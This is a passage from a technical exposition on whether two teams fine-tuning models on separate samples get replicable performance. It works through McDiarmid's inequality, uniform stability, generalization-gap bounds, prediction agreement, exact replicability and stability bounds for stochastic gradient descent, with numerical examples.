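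The required n is proportional to κ²/ε². At κ = 1, halving the tolerance ε from one percentage point to half a point raises n from about 37,000 to 148,000, and doubling it to two points lowers n to about 9,200. The failure probability ρ has much less effect because n depends on it only logarithmically. With the tolerance at one point, lowering ρ from 5% to 1% raises n to about 53,000, and lowering it to 0.1% raises n to about 76,000.

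The two teams have only 6,000 examples each. With κ = 1, their bound on ρ is 2e^{−0.6}, or 1.10, which is no restriction on a probability. We can also solve the formula for the tolerance:

ε = κ √( ln(2/ρ) / n ).

At ρ = 0.05 and n = 6,000, the bound is 2.5 percentage points for κ = 1 and 25 points for κ = 10. A bound of one point would require κ to be at most 0.40 and c at most 0.000067. Replacing any one of the 6,000 sentence pairs, even with a mislabelled or nonsensical one, could then change accuracy by no more than about one correct answer per 15,000 test examples.

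The simple limit of nc from the previous section equals κ, so it doesn't depend on n. McDiarmid's inequality improves on this limit when n exceeds ln 40, which means with four or more examples. But if κ is no larger than ε, the simple limit alone guarantees that performance replicates.

For the frozen network with a regularized linear layer on top, a λ of about 5 would bring the requirement down to 6,000 examples. Here ε = 0.01 is a difference in average logistic loss, not one percentage point of accuracy. With a regularizer this strong, the layer can learn little. At the minimum, λw must balance the average gradient of the losses, whose length is at most L, so the weight vector is no longer than L/λ = 0.2. With feature vectors no longer than 1, all scores lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and predicted probabilities between 45% and 55%. A more ordinary λ = 0.01 allows much larger weights but raises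 the sample size needed for the guarantee to 1.5 billion examples, about 250,000 times what each team has. Since κ = 200 is an upper limit, a particular source D may require far fewer.

### Sensitivity has to fall faster than 1/√n

The formula for n assumes that κ stays constant as the training set grows. Suppose instead that c falls as κ/n^a for some power a. Then nc² = κ²n^{1−2a}, and the bound becomes

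ρ ≤ 2 exp( −ε² n^{2a−1} / κ² ).

More data lowers this bound only if a is greater than 1/2. In that case, solving for n gives

n ≥ ( κ² ln(2/ρ) / ε² )^{1/(2a−1)}.

The quantity in brackets is 36,889 for κ = 1, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, and the power to which we raise it grows quickly as a approaches 1/2:

| Power a in c = 1/n^a | Exponent 1/(2a − 1) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36,889 |
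| 0.9 | 1.25 | 511,000 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.4 billion |
| 0.6 | 5 | 7 × 10²² |
| 0.5 or less | – | no number is enough |

When a = 1/2, the bound is 2 exp(−ε²/κ²) at every sample size. It can still be useful if κ is small enough, in this case below 0.0052. When a < 1/2, the bound gets worse as n grows, because the number of examples increases faster than the square of each example's influence falls.

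A tighter proof would not remove the threshold. The number of heads in n fair coin flips, multiplied by κ/√n, is exactly at the threshold because changing one flip changes the result by at most κ/√n. The number of heads has a standard deviation of √n/2, so the scaled version has a standard deviation of κ/2 for every n. Since this spread doesn't shrink as n grows, no valid bound based on c and n alone can shrink either.

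For this reason, some of the rates in the previous section are too slow. Kearns and Ron's general guarantee for minimizing training error shrinks no faster than 1/√n, so it would not be enough even if it held for every training set. The biased coin is worse because c stays at 0.2 for every n. At 6,000 examples, the general tolerance, c√(n ln(2/ρ)), is about 30, although two risks in that example can never differ by more than 0.2.

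Regularized learning can also reach the threshold. A larger training set can support a more flexible model, so a team might weaken the regularizer as it collects data. If it sets λ = 1/√n with L = 1, the upper bound on c becomes 2/(λn) = 2/√n. This stability bound still improves with n, but the replicability bound doesn't. In general, if λ is proportional to n^(−a), more data improves the replicability bound only when a < 1/2.

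### A coin whose answer is known

In one small learning problem we can compare the bound with the exact answer. A procedure sees n = 1,000 flips of a fair coin, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0. It predicts the fraction of heads, p̂, for every future flip, and its loss on a flip z is (p̂ − z)². Since z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the population risk is

f(S) = ½ p̂² + ½ (1 − p̂)² = ¼ + (p̂ − ½)².

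The first term is the unavoidable loss from the randomness of the coin, and the second is the cost of a wrong estimate.

To find c, look for the training set where one flip matters most. Turning one tail into a head raises p̂ by 1/n and changes the risk by (1/n)[2(p̂ − ½) + 1/n]. This is largest when the other 999 flips are all heads and p̂ goes from 0.999 to 1. The risk then rises by 0.5² − 0.499² = 0.000999, so c = 0.000999 and κ = 0.999. For ρ = 0.05, the bound allows a difference in risk of

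ε = 0.999 × √(3.689/1,000) = 0.061.

We can approximate the true value because p̂ − ½ is close to normal with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The difference between the two risks is therefore about (Z₁² − Z₂²)/(4n), where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The numerator factors into (Z₁ − Z₂)(Z₁ + Z₂). These factors are independent normals with variance 2, so their product has the same distribution as 2UV, where U and V are independent standard normals. The absolute difference in risk is thus about |UV|/(2n). The 95th percentile of |UV| is 2.18, and dividing by 2n = 2,000 gives 0.0011, so the bound is about 56 times too large.

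The error is larger when measured in examples. At a tolerance of 0.01, the sample-size formula requires nearly 37,000 flips, while solving 2.18/(2n) = 0.01 gives n ≈ 110. This ratio grows as the tolerance gets smaller, because the true difference shrinks as 1/n and the bound shrinks only as 1/√n.

The bound is so loose because c comes from a training set of all heads, which has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. In a typical training set, p̂ is within a few percentage points of ½, where the risk is at its minimum and nearly flat. If p̂ is one standard deviation above ½, at 0.516, changing a tail to a head raises the risk by only about 0.00003, a thirtieth of c. The risk is similarly stable for any procedure that ends up close to a smooth minimum of its population risk, because a small error in the weights then changes the risk only on the order of the error squared. Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to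 end up there, since it minimizes the loss on the training set and may stop far from the minimum of the population risk.

An inequality from Steele (1986), which Bousquet and Elisseeff quote alongside McDiarmid's, confirms that the worst case is to blame. It uses average changes instead of the largest one:

Var(f) ≤ ½ Σᵢ E[ (f(S) − f(Sⁱ))² ],

where the replacement example in Sⁱ is a fresh draw from D. For the coin, the average squared change is (n − 1)/(2n⁴), so the variance is at most (n − 1)/(4n³) and the standard deviation at most 0.0005. The true standard deviation is 0.00035. Even with Chebyshev's inequality, which is crude, Steele's bound gives a tolerance of 0.0032 at ρ = 0.05, about a nineteenth of McDiarmid's. However, the average change depends on D, so we can't calculate it from the training procedure alone.

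McDiarmid's inequality is much tighter when changing any example can shift the result by the maximum amount in every training set. This is true of the fraction of heads, p̂, with κ = 1. For two sets of 1,000 flips, the bound on the difference between the fractions is again 0.061. The true difference has a standard deviation of 0.0224 and a 95th percentile of 0.044, so the bound is only 1.4 times too large. For a tolerance of 0.01, the normal approximation requires about 19,200 flips, roughly half of what the formula gives. No bound that uses only c and n can do much better for functions in general, because it must also hold for the fraction of heads.

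For sums such as the number of heads, McDiarmid's inequality reduces to one that Hoeffding published in 1963. Bentkus (2004) writes in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that no one improved Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Talagrand inserted missing factors into two of them. Such factors can explain a ratio like 1.4, but not one of 56.

Taking the shape of D into account might also tighten the bound, since McDiarmid's bound is the same for every distribution of the inputs. Suppose a coin lands heads only 10% of the time. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability of at least 10 heads in 20 flips at 0.17%, while the exact value is 0.0007%. A known refinement, against which Esposito and colleagues compare their method, accounts for the coin's bias and lowers the bound to 0.015%. Their method lowers it further. But for a fair coin the refinement is identical to McDiarmid's bound, so it could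 not have helped in the comparison of two sets of fair flips. Their method also applies only to sums of independent terms, because its central inequality fails for functions in general. The population risk of a fine-tuned model is not such a sum, since the effect of one example depends on the others in the training set.

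## How replicable performance differs from generalization, agreement and identical models

The previous section used McDiarmid's inequality to bound the difference between two teams' population risks. Most research on stability applies the inequality to the generalization gap instead. Other researchers require two models to make the same predictions, or even to be identical, which is stricter than requiring equal performance. A guarantee for one of these properties often doesn't imply the others.

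### Bounds on the generalization gap

Let f̂(S) be the average loss of the model A(S) on its own training set, so that the gap is f(S) − f̂(S), and let all losses lie between 0 and 1. Replacing one training example changes the risk by at most γ and the training loss by at most γ + 1/n, where the 1/n comes from the replaced example itself. The gap therefore has bounded differences of 2γ + 1/n. Its mean is at most γ, because swapping a training example for a fresh one turns the old example into a test point and changes the loss on it by at most γ. McDiarmid's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

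f(S) − f̂(S) ≤ γ + (2γ + 1/n) √( n ln(1/δ)/2 ).

This is essentially the bound that Bousquet and Elisseeff proved in 2002. The part from 1/n is ordinary sampling error of order 1/√n, which even a fixed model has. The part from stability is of order γ√n. If γ is of order 1/n, both parts shrink at the same rate, but if γ is of order 1/√n, the stability part doesn't shrink as n grows.

The second case matters in practice because regularized learning and gradient descent on convex problems reach their best expected loss when γ is of order 1/√n, as Feldman and Vondrák (2018) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. In that paper they reduced the stability term to order √γ, and in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019) they reduced it to γ times logarithmic factors. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy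 (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, simplified the proof, removed one of those factors, and asked whether the remaining log n was necessary. In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that it was not.

| Result | Stability term, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ √n √log(1/δ) |
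| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √γ √log(1/δ) |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ log n log(n/δ) |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | γ log n log(1/δ) |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | γ log(1/δ) |

Every bound also has a sampling term of order √(log(1/δ)/n). *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, November 2026) showed that no bound based only on γ, n and δ can improve on the last row by more than a constant factor. It constructed a stable procedure for which, at every p ≥ 1, the gap is at least min(1, γp + √(p/n))/256 with probability at least e⁻ᵖ.

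The improvement over 2002 comes from cancellation between training examples. For each i, take the model trained with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example, and let gᵢ be its risk minus its loss on zᵢ, averaged over the fresh example. Bousquet and colleagues show that the gap is within 2γ of the average of the gᵢ. Since zᵢ is a new test point for a model that never saw it, gᵢ has mean zero whatever the other examples are. Replacing some other example zⱼ changes gᵢ by at most 2γ. Write gᵢ′ for gᵢ after replacing zⱼ, and gⱼ′ for gⱼ after replacing zᵢ. Then

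E[ gᵢ gⱼ ] = E[ (gᵢ − gᵢ′)(gⱼ − gⱼ′) ] ≤ 4γ²,

because the three extra products on the right each contain a factor that averages to zero while the other factor stays fixed. The mean square of the average of the gᵢ is therefore at most 4γ² + 1/n, which has no factor of √n next to γ.

With 6,000 examples, γ = 1/√n = 0.013 and δ = 0.05, the newer bounds are weaker than one would expect from their rates. The 2002 formula limits the gap to 2.5, which is useless for losses between 0 and 1. The August 2026 paper has explicit constants, and combining them with Markov's inequality gives a limit of 3.6, which falls below 1 only at about 76,000 examples. A simpler 2018 result by Feldman and Vondrák bounds the mean square of the gap by 16γ² + 2/n, which limits the gap to 0.24 by Chebyshev's inequality. The logarithmic bounds are tighter than this only when δ is much smaller.

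### A gap of zero with variable performance

None of these improvements applies to replicability on the basis of stability alone. Suppose each training example carries a sign sᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It could record whether a sentence pair has an even or odd number of characters. Consider a procedure whose model has the same loss on every test point:

loss = ½ + (γ/2)(s₁ + … + sₙ), clipped to stay between 0 and 1.

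For example, suppose the correct answer is always 0, the loss is the absolute error, and the model always predicts the number on the right. Replacing one training example changes the sum by at most 2 and the loss by at most γ, so the procedure has uniform stability γ. Because a trained model has the same loss on every example, its average loss over the training set equals its average loss over D, and the gap is zero for every training set.

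The risk, however, varies with the sum of the signs. That sum has a standard deviation of √n, so the standard deviation of the risk is γ√n/2 as long as clipping is rare. For n = 6,000 and γ = 0.001, this is 3.9 percentage points. Two teams' risks would differ by more than one point 86% of the time, and the 95th percentile of their difference is 10.7 points. McDiarmid's bound is 14.9 points, only 1.4 times as large. The factor √n that later work removed from bounds on the gap therefore still applies to replicability, because when one training example shifts the loss in the same direction everywhere, the shift cancels in the difference between test and training loss but remains in the risk.

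This procedure is not designed to reduce its training loss. The work on the gap becomes useful if we also know that training comes close to the best achievable risk. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model's risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most η. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, two teams' risks both lie in the same interval of length η, so they differ by at most η.

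Feldman and Vondrák prove such a guarantee, with η of order log(n/δ)/√n, for convex losses with bounded weights and a regularizer of λ = log(n)/√n. The McDiarmid bound for the same λ shrinks only as 1/log n and is still 0.44 at 6,000 examples. For L-Lipschitz losses that are strongly convex with curvature at least λ, as in the squared-loss coin example, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen lower η to order L² log(1/δ)/(λn). Both results require a convex loss, but the loss is not convex when a whole network is fine-tuned, and neither result has a constant small enough to make the bound informative at 6,000 examples.

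### Perfect replication without stability

Performance can replicate perfectly when γ = 1, as the majority vote over fair coin flips showed. With a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, the gap can be large as well. If the inputs are distinct points on a line and a fair coin decides each label regardless of the input, the classifier makes no mistakes on its own training set, because each example is its own nearest neighbour. On a new input it is wrong exactly half the time, because the new label is independent of everything the classifier has seen.

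Its population risk is therefore 1/2 for every training set, so its performance replicates with ρ = 0 at every tolerance. But the gap is 1/2, and relabelling one example reverses the prediction at that point, so γ = 1. Stability is sufficient but not necessary for replicable performance.

Similarly, a network that fits all its fine-tuning examples perfectly has zero training loss, so its gap equals its risk, and no bound on the gap can be smaller than the risk. Bousquet and colleagues suggest comparing the risk with the leave-one-out estimate instead, which correctly averages 1/2 in the coin-flip example. They add that proving useful stability results for realistic procedures of this kind would take more work.

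### Equal accuracy and different predictions

Two models with the same accuracy can be wrong about different inputs. If both are 90% accurate, they disagree on 0% of inputs when they make identical mistakes and on 20% when their mistakes never overlap. With two classes and independent mistakes, they disagree on 18%. In general, their disagreement rate is at least the difference between their error rates and at most the sum. If the accuracies of 82.4% and 81.1% in the opening example were exact, the two teams' models could disagree on between 1.3% and 36.5% of sentence pairs.

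Replicable performance doesn't narrow this range. In the extreme case, the majority vote over fair coin flips, two teams with separate samples choose opposite labels about half the time. When they do, they disagree on every input.

Equally accurate models can give conflicting predictions for the same input, which matters when a prediction affects a person. In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) study this problem in language models fine-tuned on small tables, such as records of loan applicants, whose rows they convert into sentences. They call it "fine-tuning multiplicity" when the conflicting models were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. A different seed or a small change in the training data can cause it. In a test with two-dimensional synthetic data, they changed only the seed. The models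 reached similar accuracy, but each had scattered patches of opposite predictions in different places, some of them in regions where one would expect a confident and uniform answer.

How much models appear to disagree depends on the measure. Pairwise disagreement is the share of inputs on which two models differ, averaged over all pairs. Arbitrariness, which Hamman and colleagues also use, is the share of inputs on which at least two models in the set differ. Suppose ten models are each wrong on a different tenth of the inputs. Every pair disagrees on 20% of inputs, but arbitrariness is 100%, because on every input one model is wrong and the other nine are right.

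Hamman and colleagues also propose a score that needs only one model. They sample points near an input in the model's embedding space, where inputs are represented as numerical vectors. The score is the average confidence at those points minus their average difference from the confidence at the input. If confidence is 0.9 at the input and at all its neighbours, the score is 0.9. If confidence is still 0.9 at the input but 0.1 at half the neighbours, the score falls to 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. On six public datasets, including German Credit and Diabetes, this score predicted consistency across fine-tuned models better than confidence alone. Their theoretical guarantee depends on assumptions about how the other fine-tuned models behave near the input.

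Uniform stability does limit disagreement. For a fixed test point z, the loss ℓ(A(S), z) has bounded differences of γ, as the risk does, so the argument for two training sets also applies to this loss. With a shared seed, the two models' losses at z differ by at most γ√(n ln(2/ρ)) with probability at least 1 − ρ. A bound on the risk sensitivity c gives no such guarantee, because it limits only the change in average loss over test points.

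### Agreement without coordination

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove agreement without using stability and without a shared seed. They consider models that predict a number and measure disagreement by D₁₂ = E[(f₁(x) − f₂(x))²], where f₁ and f₂ are the two models' predictions. Their main tool compares both models with their average, f̄ = (f₁ + f₂)/2. Expanding the squares gives

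D₁₂ = 2[ MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 MSE(f̄) ],

where MSE is the mean squared error over D. If averaging two models barely reduces the error, the models must already make similar predictions. For example, if each has an error of 0.10 and their average has 0.09, then D₁₂ = 0.04, and the typical difference between predictions is 0.2. Nobody has to build the averaged model, because it serves only as a reference point in the proof.

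The remaining step is to show that the average cannot be much better than either model. For neural networks, Eaton and colleagues use the fact that the average of two networks of size s is itself a network of size 2s. Let R(s) be the lowest error that any network of size s can reach, and suppose training gets within e of it. Then MSE(f₁) and MSE(f₂) are at most R(s) + e, while MSE(f̄) is at least R(2s), and so

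D₁₂ ≤ 4[ R(s) − R(2s) + e ].

If doubling the size would lower the best error only from 0.100 to 0.099, and e is negligible, then D₁₂ is at most 0.004. The paper has similar results for three other methods:

- For stacking, which fits a linear combination of k independently trained models, expected disagreement is at most four times the drop in error from k to 2k models. The factor of four is the best possible.
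- For gradient boosting, which adds simple models one at a time to correct the remaining errors, disagreement falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps.
- For regression trees, it depends on how much the best error drops when the depth doubles.

These bounds require the error curve to be flat at the chosen size, but they don't require the models to be accurate. Because errors lie between 0 and 1, they cannot keep falling by more than α, so the drop must be at most α at some k up to 2^(1/α). For α = 0.01, however, this limit is 2¹⁰⁰, so Eaton and colleagues recommend measuring the curve on held-out data.

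For fine-tuning, the assumption that e is small is hard to justify, because gradient descent from a pre-trained starting point may end far from the best network of its size. If e is small, performance replicates even without the anchoring argument, since both errors lie between R(s) and R(s) + e. The anchoring argument is used to show that the predictions agree too.

### Exact replicability

The strictest requirement is that both teams obtain the identical model. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, introduced it in a form that lets the teams share their random bits r. A procedure is exactly ρ-replicable if, for every distribution D,

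Pr[ A(S; r) = A(S′; r) ] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S and S′ are independent samples from D. Impagliazzo and colleagues first called this property "reproducibility" and later changed the term to "replicability".

Estimating a proportion shows why the shared bits help. Suppose both teams estimate the fraction of positive labels in D, and the true value is near one half. Their estimates will almost never be equal, so they need to round them to report the same value. If they round to a fixed grid and the true value lies on the boundary between two cells, each team's estimate is about equally likely to fall on either side, and the teams report different values about half the time. More data doesn't help, because the true value still lies on the boundary.

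With randomized rounding, the teams instead use shared random bits to choose where the grid starts. Each cell has width w, and each team reports the midpoint of the cell that contains its sample fraction. Two fractions a distance d < w apart land in different cells only if a boundary falls between them, which happens with probability d/w. If the teams find 0.6012 and 0.6021 and use cells of width 0.02, they report the same number with probability 95.5%. If each team had chosen its own grid, their reports would almost never match.

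The price is a larger sample. For a fraction near one half, the average distance between two sample fractions is about 1/√(πn), so ρ is about 1/(w√(πn)), and

n ≈ 1 / (π ρ² w²).

Rounding moves each fraction by at most w/2, so w can be at most 0.02 if this shift is to stay within one percentage point. With w = 0.02 and ρ = 0.05, getting identical reports requires about 318,000 examples, while about 19,200 are enough for two unrounded fractions to lie within one point of each other 95% of the time. The gap widens at ρ = 0.01, where keeping the unrounded fractions within one point takes about 33,000 examples and getting identical reports takes about 8 million, because the number required for identical reports grows as 1/ρ².

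*Reproducibility in Learning* extends the idea to all statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimates of averages, and describes the increase in sample size as modest. But the increase grows with the number of averages. In the formula above, dividing the failure probability equally among 100 rounded averages multiplies n by 10,000. Gradient descent also uses data through averages, and it computes a new one for every weight at every step.

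### Why the random bits have to be shared

Rounding to a fixed grid fails for a general reason. As the true fraction moves from 0 to 1, the probability of each possible report changes continuously. If some report had a probability above one half at every fraction, it would have to be the same report throughout, and it would be wrong for most fractions. So at some fraction no report has a probability above one half, and two independent runs match at most half the time. Hopkins and Moran (2025), in *The Role of Randomness in Stability*, cite a proof that this limit of one half holds for every non-trivial statistical task. *Replicability and stability in learning* (2023) studies a weaker goal that doesn't need shared bits, which is that the output almost always comes from a short list. For example, with a fixed grid and enough data, the report is almost always one of two neighbouring values.

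Few shared bits are needed if the best deterministic procedure matches itself fairly often. Hopkins and Moran show that if it does so with probability at least h, then log₂(1/h) + log₂(1/ρ) bits, rounded up, are enough. For h = 1/4 and ρ = 0.05, this is seven bits.

*On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) compares the shared bits to the random seed in ordinary training. But giving two fine-tuning runs the same seed is not enough to make them exactly replicable, because different training examples still produce slightly different gradients and therefore different weights. The procedure also has to use the shared randomness to round those differences away.

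For some problems, no amount of rounding works. In the threshold problem, every input above an unknown number has a positive label. With n training examples, a threshold placed anywhere between the highest negative and the lowest positive example has an error above t with probability at most 2e^(−nt), whatever the distribution of inputs. With 6,000 examples, two teams' error rates therefore differ by less than 0.08 percentage points at least 95% of the time. Yet *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) cites the known result that no procedure can learn thresholds with exact replicability for all distributions. The same paper proves that shared randomness remains necessary even if the two classifiers need to agree on only half the inputs. The agreement results of Eaton and colleagues are compatible with this because they measure the distance between numerical predictions. When labels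 are fair coin flips, two regression models can both predict values close to 0.5, but two classifiers must each choose one label, and their choices can differ.

### Cost in examples and computing time

Arora and Zhang (2026), in *Replicable Machine Learning*, measure the loss in accuracy from requiring exact replicability as excess risk, the amount by which a model's risk exceeds the lowest possible. For Lipschitz losses in general, including non-convex ones, one procedure achieves the optimal order of 1/√n, but its running time grows exponentially. Their faster methods are less accurate. For strongly convex losses with d weights, minimizing the training loss and then applying randomized rounding gives an excess risk of order √d/(ρ√n), up to logarithmic factors. For convex losses in general, the order is n^(−1/4).

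For a linear layer with 768 weights on top of a frozen network, if we set ρ = 0.05 and ignore constants and logarithms, √d/(ρ√n) is 7.2 at 6,000 examples and falls to 0.01 only at about 3 billion. These are upper bounds for one method, so a better method may need fewer examples. Arora and Zhang also extend their techniques to very wide neural networks in a regime where training behaves almost like a linear model. This is closer to fine-tuning but still a special case.

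### The connection with differential privacy

Differential privacy protects the individuals in a dataset by requiring that replacing one example hardly changes the probability of any output. In the usual definition, each probability may grow by a factor of at most eᵃ, plus a small constant b. Feldman and Vondrák note that when b = 0, the loss at any test point, averaged over the seed, has uniform stability of at most eᵃ − 1. Because of the averaging, this holds even for the 0–1 loss, for which γ can only be 0 or 1 if the procedure is deterministic. However, the privacy requirement would have to be extremely strict to be useful here. For a tolerance of one point with 6,000 examples, c can be at most 0.000067, so a could be no larger either.

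Exact replicability compares a procedure's outputs on two entirely new samples, while privacy compares its outputs on two samples that differ in one example. *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) connects the two. Hopkins and Moran describe how to make a private procedure from one that often repeats its output. The new procedure runs the original on many separate batches of data and chooses among the recurring outputs with some added noise. One person's example affects only one batch, so the noise hides that person's contribution. In the other direction, they show that a sufficiently private procedure with k random bits must have some output whose probability is about 2⁻ᵏ, and they use this to build a deterministic procedure that repeats its output with similar probability. Both conversions require extra data.

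### Which property implies which

Identical models have identical predictions and risks, so when the teams share their random bits, exact replicability implies both agreement and replicable performance. It also implies a small generalization gap. With probability at least 1 − ρ, training on S gives the same model as training on S′. The model trained on S′ never used S, so S is a fresh test set for it. If S has 6,000 examples, then by Hoeffding's inequality that model's average loss on S is within 1.8 percentage points of its risk with 95% probability. The gap for the model trained on S is therefore at most 1.8 points with probability at least 0.95 − ρ.

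Agreement between models does not alone guarantee a small gap between training and test error. For example, a classifier could memorize the labels of its training inputs and answer "positive" everywhere else. If inputs never repeat and labels are coin flips, any two such classifiers agree on essentially all new inputs, but the gap is 1/2. Under the 0–1 loss, agreement implies replicable performance, because the error rates of two models that disagree on a share q of inputs can differ by at most q.

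| If a procedure has this property | Small gap | Replicable performance | Agreement | Identical models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability with γ well below 1/√n | yes | yes | yes, in the loss at each test point | no |
| Small generalization gap | – | no | no | no |
| Replicable performance | no | – | no | no |
| Agreement on most inputs | no | yes | – | no |
| Exact replicability | yes | yes | yes | – |

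The first row assumes a shared seed. Uniform stability allows small differences everywhere, so it doesn't make models identical. For example, two regularized linear layers trained on different samples will usually have slightly different weights, however large λ is.

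## How stable fine-tuning is according to theory

To apply the replicability bound to a real fine-tuning procedure, we need a provable value of c. Proving one is easy when training changes only a final layer and harder when gradient descent changes the whole network. For the optimizers that teams use, proofs are mostly missing. The stability bounds below for gradient-based training apply to a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, not to accuracy.

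### A trained layer on frozen features

Training only a linear layer on top of a frozen network, also called head tuning, is regularized convex learning, for which we already have κ ≤ 2L²/λ. For the logistic loss, L is the maximum length of a feature vector. Many language models normalize their final features so that the coordinates have a mean square of about one. A vector with 768 such coordinates has a length of about √768, or 27.7, so L² is about 768 and the bound becomes κ ≤ 1,536/λ. With 6,000 examples, a tolerance of 0.01 requires κ ≤ 0.40, and the bound guarantees this only if λ is at least 3,840.

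Dividing all the features by 27.7 lowers L to 1 and the required λ to 5 but doesn't change the classifier, because only the ratio L²/λ matters. This ratio is also the upper limit on the layer's scores, so the bound on κ is twice that limit. To give any input a probability of 95%, the layer must produce a score of about 2.9. The bound on κ is then at least 5.9, and the guarantee requires about 1.3 million examples.

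The derivation assumed that training reaches the exact minimum. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) removed this assumption in *Train faster, generalize better*. They proved the same bound, 2L²/(λn), for stochastic gradient descent on a regularized convex loss, stopped after any number of steps. Their L is slightly larger because it also covers the gradient of the regularizer.

### Gradient descent on neighbouring training sets

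Stochastic gradient descent picks a training example at random, computes the gradient of its loss, and moves the weights a small step against that gradient, scaled by the learning rate η. Hardt and colleagues run this procedure on S and on Sⁱ with the same seed, so both runs start from the same weights and pick the same positions in the same order. The runs are identical until they first pick position i. After that, their weights can differ, and we track the distance δ between them.

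Suppose the loss is convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth. β-smoothness means that the gradients at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between the points.

**When both runs pick the same example**, they don't move apart. Let w and w′ be their weights and g and g′ their gradients. Convexity and smoothness together imply that (w − w′)·(g − g′) ≥ ‖g − g′‖²/β. Expanding the square gives

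‖(w − ηg) − (w′ − ηg′)‖² ≤ ‖w − w′‖² − η(2/β − η)‖g − g′‖²,

and the last term cannot increase the distance if η ≤ 2/β.

When the two runs pick the example that differs, each moves by at most ηL, possibly in opposite directions, so the distance between them grows by at most 2ηL.

At each step, the probability of picking position i is 1/n, so the expected distance grows by at most 2ηL/n. After T steps it is at most 2LηT/n, and applying the Lipschitz property once more gives

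γ ≤ 2L²ηT/n.

The formula also holds when each step averages the gradients of a batch of b examples, because the differing example is b times as likely to appear in a step but has 1/b of the weight.

Hardt and colleagues average the loss over the seed before comparing the two training sets, so their γ limits the change in seed-averaged risk. We can drop the averaging if training goes through the whole shuffled dataset once per epoch, as fine-tuning code usually does. Every example then appears exactly E times in E epochs, and each appearance adds at most 2ηL/b to the distance, so γ ≤ 2L²ηE/b for every seed.

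### What happens with a fixed number of epochs

Teams usually choose a number of epochs, not a number of steps. With E epochs and batches of size b, T = nE/b, and n cancels from the convex bound:

c ≤ 2L²ηE/b.

More data reduces each example's share of a step but increases the number of steps in the same proportion, so c doesn't shrink. The tolerance c√(n ln(2/ρ)) therefore grows with √n, and the replicability bound gets worse with more data.

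The table shows the guaranteed tolerance, in units of loss, at ρ = 0.05. It uses η = 0.00002, three epochs and batches of 32, which are common settings for fine-tuning BERT-like models. It is only an illustration, because it assumes a convex loss and plain gradient descent.

| L | Bound on c | ε at n = 6,000 | ε at n = 60,000 | ε at n = 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000375 | 0.0006 | 0.0018 | 0.0056 |
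| 10 | 0.000375 | 0.056 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.0375 | 5.6 | 18 | 56 |

The first row's excellent result is for a model that hardly trains, because L = 1. Each of the 563 steps moves the weights by at most ηL, so the total movement is at most 0.011. No loss can change by more than that, so an untrained two-class model's loss would barely fall from 0.69.

In general, T steps can change a loss by at most L²ηT, and the bound on κ is twice that. With 6,000 examples, a tolerance of 0.01 requires κ ≤ 0.40, so training could lower any loss by at most 0.20. At this sample size, the bound guarantees replication only for procedures that cannot learn much, as was also the case with the frozen network.

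Some losses do produce this growth with √n. With the linear loss −Lzw from the earlier one-number example, each training value z moves the weight by LηE/b in its own direction, whatever the other examples are. The final weight is therefore a sum of n independent terms, and its standard deviation grows with √n. The standard deviation of the risk also grows with √n if the average of z over D is not zero. A curved loss behaves differently because its gradient shrinks near the minimum and later steps partly undo earlier ones. The regularized bound 2L²/(λn) includes this effect, but the bound for general convex losses cannot.

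A team can restore the 1/n rate by fixing the number of steps instead of the number of epochs. But 563 steps of 32 examples use only 18,000 examples, so any further data would go unused. The team can also increase the batch size in proportion to n, or lower the learning rate η as n grows. If the number of epochs and the batch size stay fixed, η has to fall faster than 1/√n for the replicability bound to improve.

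### Where differences grow in a non-convex loss

When the loss is not convex, the runs can separate even on steps where they use the same example. Imagine a ridge between two valleys, with one run slightly to the left of the top and the other slightly to the right. The same loss then pushes them in opposite directions. Smoothness limits how fast this can happen: each shared step multiplies the distance by at most 1 + ηβ. With a constant learning rate, adding up the contributions gives

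γ ≤ (2L²/(βn)) (e^{ηβT} − 1).

As β approaches zero, this becomes the convex bound. Otherwise it grows exponentially with the number of steps, and so with n if the number of epochs is fixed. For the settings above, it exceeds the convex bound by these factors:

| β | n = 6,000 | n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 6,800 |
| 1,000 | 6,800 | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |

Hardt and colleagues avoid the exponential by letting the learning rate decay as s/t at step t, for some constant s. They also use the fact that the runs stay identical until they reach the differing example. The probability of reaching it within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. If it comes later, the learning rate has already fallen and the distance has less time to grow. For losses between 0 and 1, choosing the best t₀ gives

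γ ≤ (1 + 1/(βs))/(n − 1) · (2sL²)^{1/(βs+1)} · T^{βs/(βs+1)}.

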